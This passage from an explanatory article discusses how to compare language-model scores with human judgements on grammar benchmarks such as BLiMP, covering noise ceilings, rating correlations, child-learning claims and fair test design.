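|---|---|---|
| People correct, when they decided | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| "Cannot decide" | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| Models correct, yes/no method | 90.0% | 83.3% |

On pairs with very rare words, people cited an unknown word in over half of their undecided answers. The models appear to score 4 points below people on these pairs, but they would be 8 points ahead if undecided people had been forced to guess, because about 75% of all human answers would then have been correct. White and Arase warn against comparing the human and model levels, because the two figures cover different sets of answers.

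The audit is more useful for explaining the models' decline. When the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two of the three people agreed with the label, the models' drop from common to very rare words shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so some of the apparent weakness came from pairs that people also found unclear. In three paradigms where the models hadn't declined, people's scores stayed at about 98% even though they rated the sentences with very rare words as unnatural.

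### How well could any model predict people?

Scoring a model against people's choices instead of the labels avoids rewarding it for agreeing with bad labels. But people disagree, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every answer. The highest score that this disagreement allows is called the noise ceiling, and researchers often estimate it from how well one person's choices predict other people's.

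On BLiMP, a single judge agrees with the majority of the remaining judges on 86.9% of pairs. The three models that Tang and Qu asked to choose between the sentences scored 93.7% to 95.3%. They could exceed the single-judge figure because one person's vote includes that person's mistakes, while a model only has to pick the answer most people give. The single-judge figure is therefore a useful reference point but not a true ceiling.

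The highest possible score for predicting individual votes is that of a program that always picks the majority's choice, which is about 89% on BLiMP. A score of 87% may therefore sound mediocre, but it would be close to the maximum.

These scores are still weak evidence of which model is most like people, because most pairs are easy. If two models give the same answer on 95% of 335 pairs, only about 17 pairs can show which one predicts people better. A researcher with a fixed budget could run both models on the whole benchmark, then collect human judgements mainly for the pairs on which they disagree. The researcher could not use those pairs to estimate overall accuracy, because they would not be a random sample.

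Predicting the strength of a preference has a ceiling too. If measured support has a reliability of *R*, the highest correlation to expect from a model that knew every pair's true support is

√*R*

For BLiMP, where *R* is about 0.70 with 20 judges, the ceiling is 0.84. With five judges, it would be 0.61. A correlation of 0.5 is about 60% of the ceiling with 20 judges and 82% with five, so raw correlations from studies with different numbers of judges shouldn't be compared.

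A single person is an especially misleading ceiling here. By the same reliability figures, one BLiMP judge's votes would correlate with the other judges' support at only about 0.27, so a model that reached 0.3 would score higher than a single person but still be far below 0.84.

### Comparing the strength of preferences

A model gets a pair right if it prefers the acceptable sentence, however slightly. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calls this an "extremely lenient notion of success". A forced choice is equally lenient for people, but collecting many people's choices at least shows whether the preference is widely shared. Comparing the model's margin with the strength of people's preferences is a more demanding test.

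The 2025 paper on string probability by Hu and colleagues explains why the two should be related. As described in the first section, when two sentences share a message *m*, the model's margin is the amount *E* by which the error lowers the log-probability. The paper treats acceptability as a mixture of how plausible the message is and how costly the errors are:

acceptability ≈ *a* × log P(*m*) − *b* × *E*

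where *a* and *b* are the weights people give to the two factors. Subtracting the bad sentence from the good one leaves *b* × *E*, so worse errors should produce larger gaps in people's ratings as well as in the model's probabilities.

The paper tested this on ratings of 1,883 English and 213 Chinese sentence pairs. It first excluded the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, since some published "pairs" were about different things. The expected correlation appeared in both languages. In English, it weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the theory predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear sign of this, perhaps because the difference in meaning varied less among the remaining pairs.

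Ratings suit this comparison better than votes, because near-unanimous votes don't show how bad the worse sentence is. A model with a much larger margin for "This is table" than for "There has been considered a man sick" would match the ratings but not the votes reported earlier.

### What the scores say about learning

Researchers also use the human figure to test whether a model can learn grammar from as little language as a child hears. If a model trained on that amount matched people, it would suggest that children can learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. Bazin and colleagues find that the BabyLM results don't support this conclusion, because no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level.

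The baseline comes from adults, but Bazin and colleagues argue that it can also be used for a model of a child, because children process syntax much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models' training is harder to defend as comparable to a child's experience. Many models go through their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once, and some of the text is nothing like what children hear. The winner of the 10-million-word track in the third challenge used no child-directed speech.

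BLiMP is also a weak test of the argument about inborn knowledge, because it mostly covers core grammar that is common in any large body of text, while the argument concerns constructions that children rarely hear. On PoSH-Bench, a benchmark built around such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and more training text didn't help. A model could therefore match BLiMP's human figure without learning the constructions that children rarely hear.

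Poor scores need the same caution. Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that studies with loosely matched sentence pairs, including one by Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023), may underestimate what models know, because differences in meaning between the two sentences can outweigh the grammatical error.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Using the same procedure for people and models is not always fair. A model that has never seen the word "grammatical" can't answer a question that uses it, even if the model has learned the grammar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against holding models to human standards without a good reason. The opposite mistake is to keep changing the model's test until the model does well while leaving the human test alone, since people would also score higher with practice, feedback and a second attempt.

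*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, asks for any differences between the model's test and the human one, and for details of the conditions people worked under, such as the resources they could use. For a forced-choice grammar test, the main differences and remedies would be:

| Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People judge a sample of pairs and the model all of them | Also give the model's score on the sample |
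| People choose a sentence, while the model's score comes from probabilities | Also ask the model the question that people answered |
| People get practice or feedback | Give the model the same examples, or leave them out for both |
| People see both sentences, while the model is asked about each one separately | Report a paired choice for the model as well |
| People sometimes click carelessly | Give the human figure with and without exclusions |

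Testing the model on the same sample also makes the comparison more precise. For each pair, the researcher takes the model's result (1 if it matches the label and 0 if not) and subtracts the pair's support. The average of these differences is the model's lead over individual people, and its margin of error is about

1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of pairs)

If a model leads by 2 points on 335 pairs and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error is 3.2 points. The model could therefore be anywhere from 1 point behind people in general to 5 points ahead. Even if all the labels are right, calling it "better than human" would be premature.

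When a benchmark has no human judgements, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for an explanation and another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. For a grammar benchmark, earlier scores can show that a new model agrees with the labels more often than its predecessors, but not whether speakers agree with those labels.
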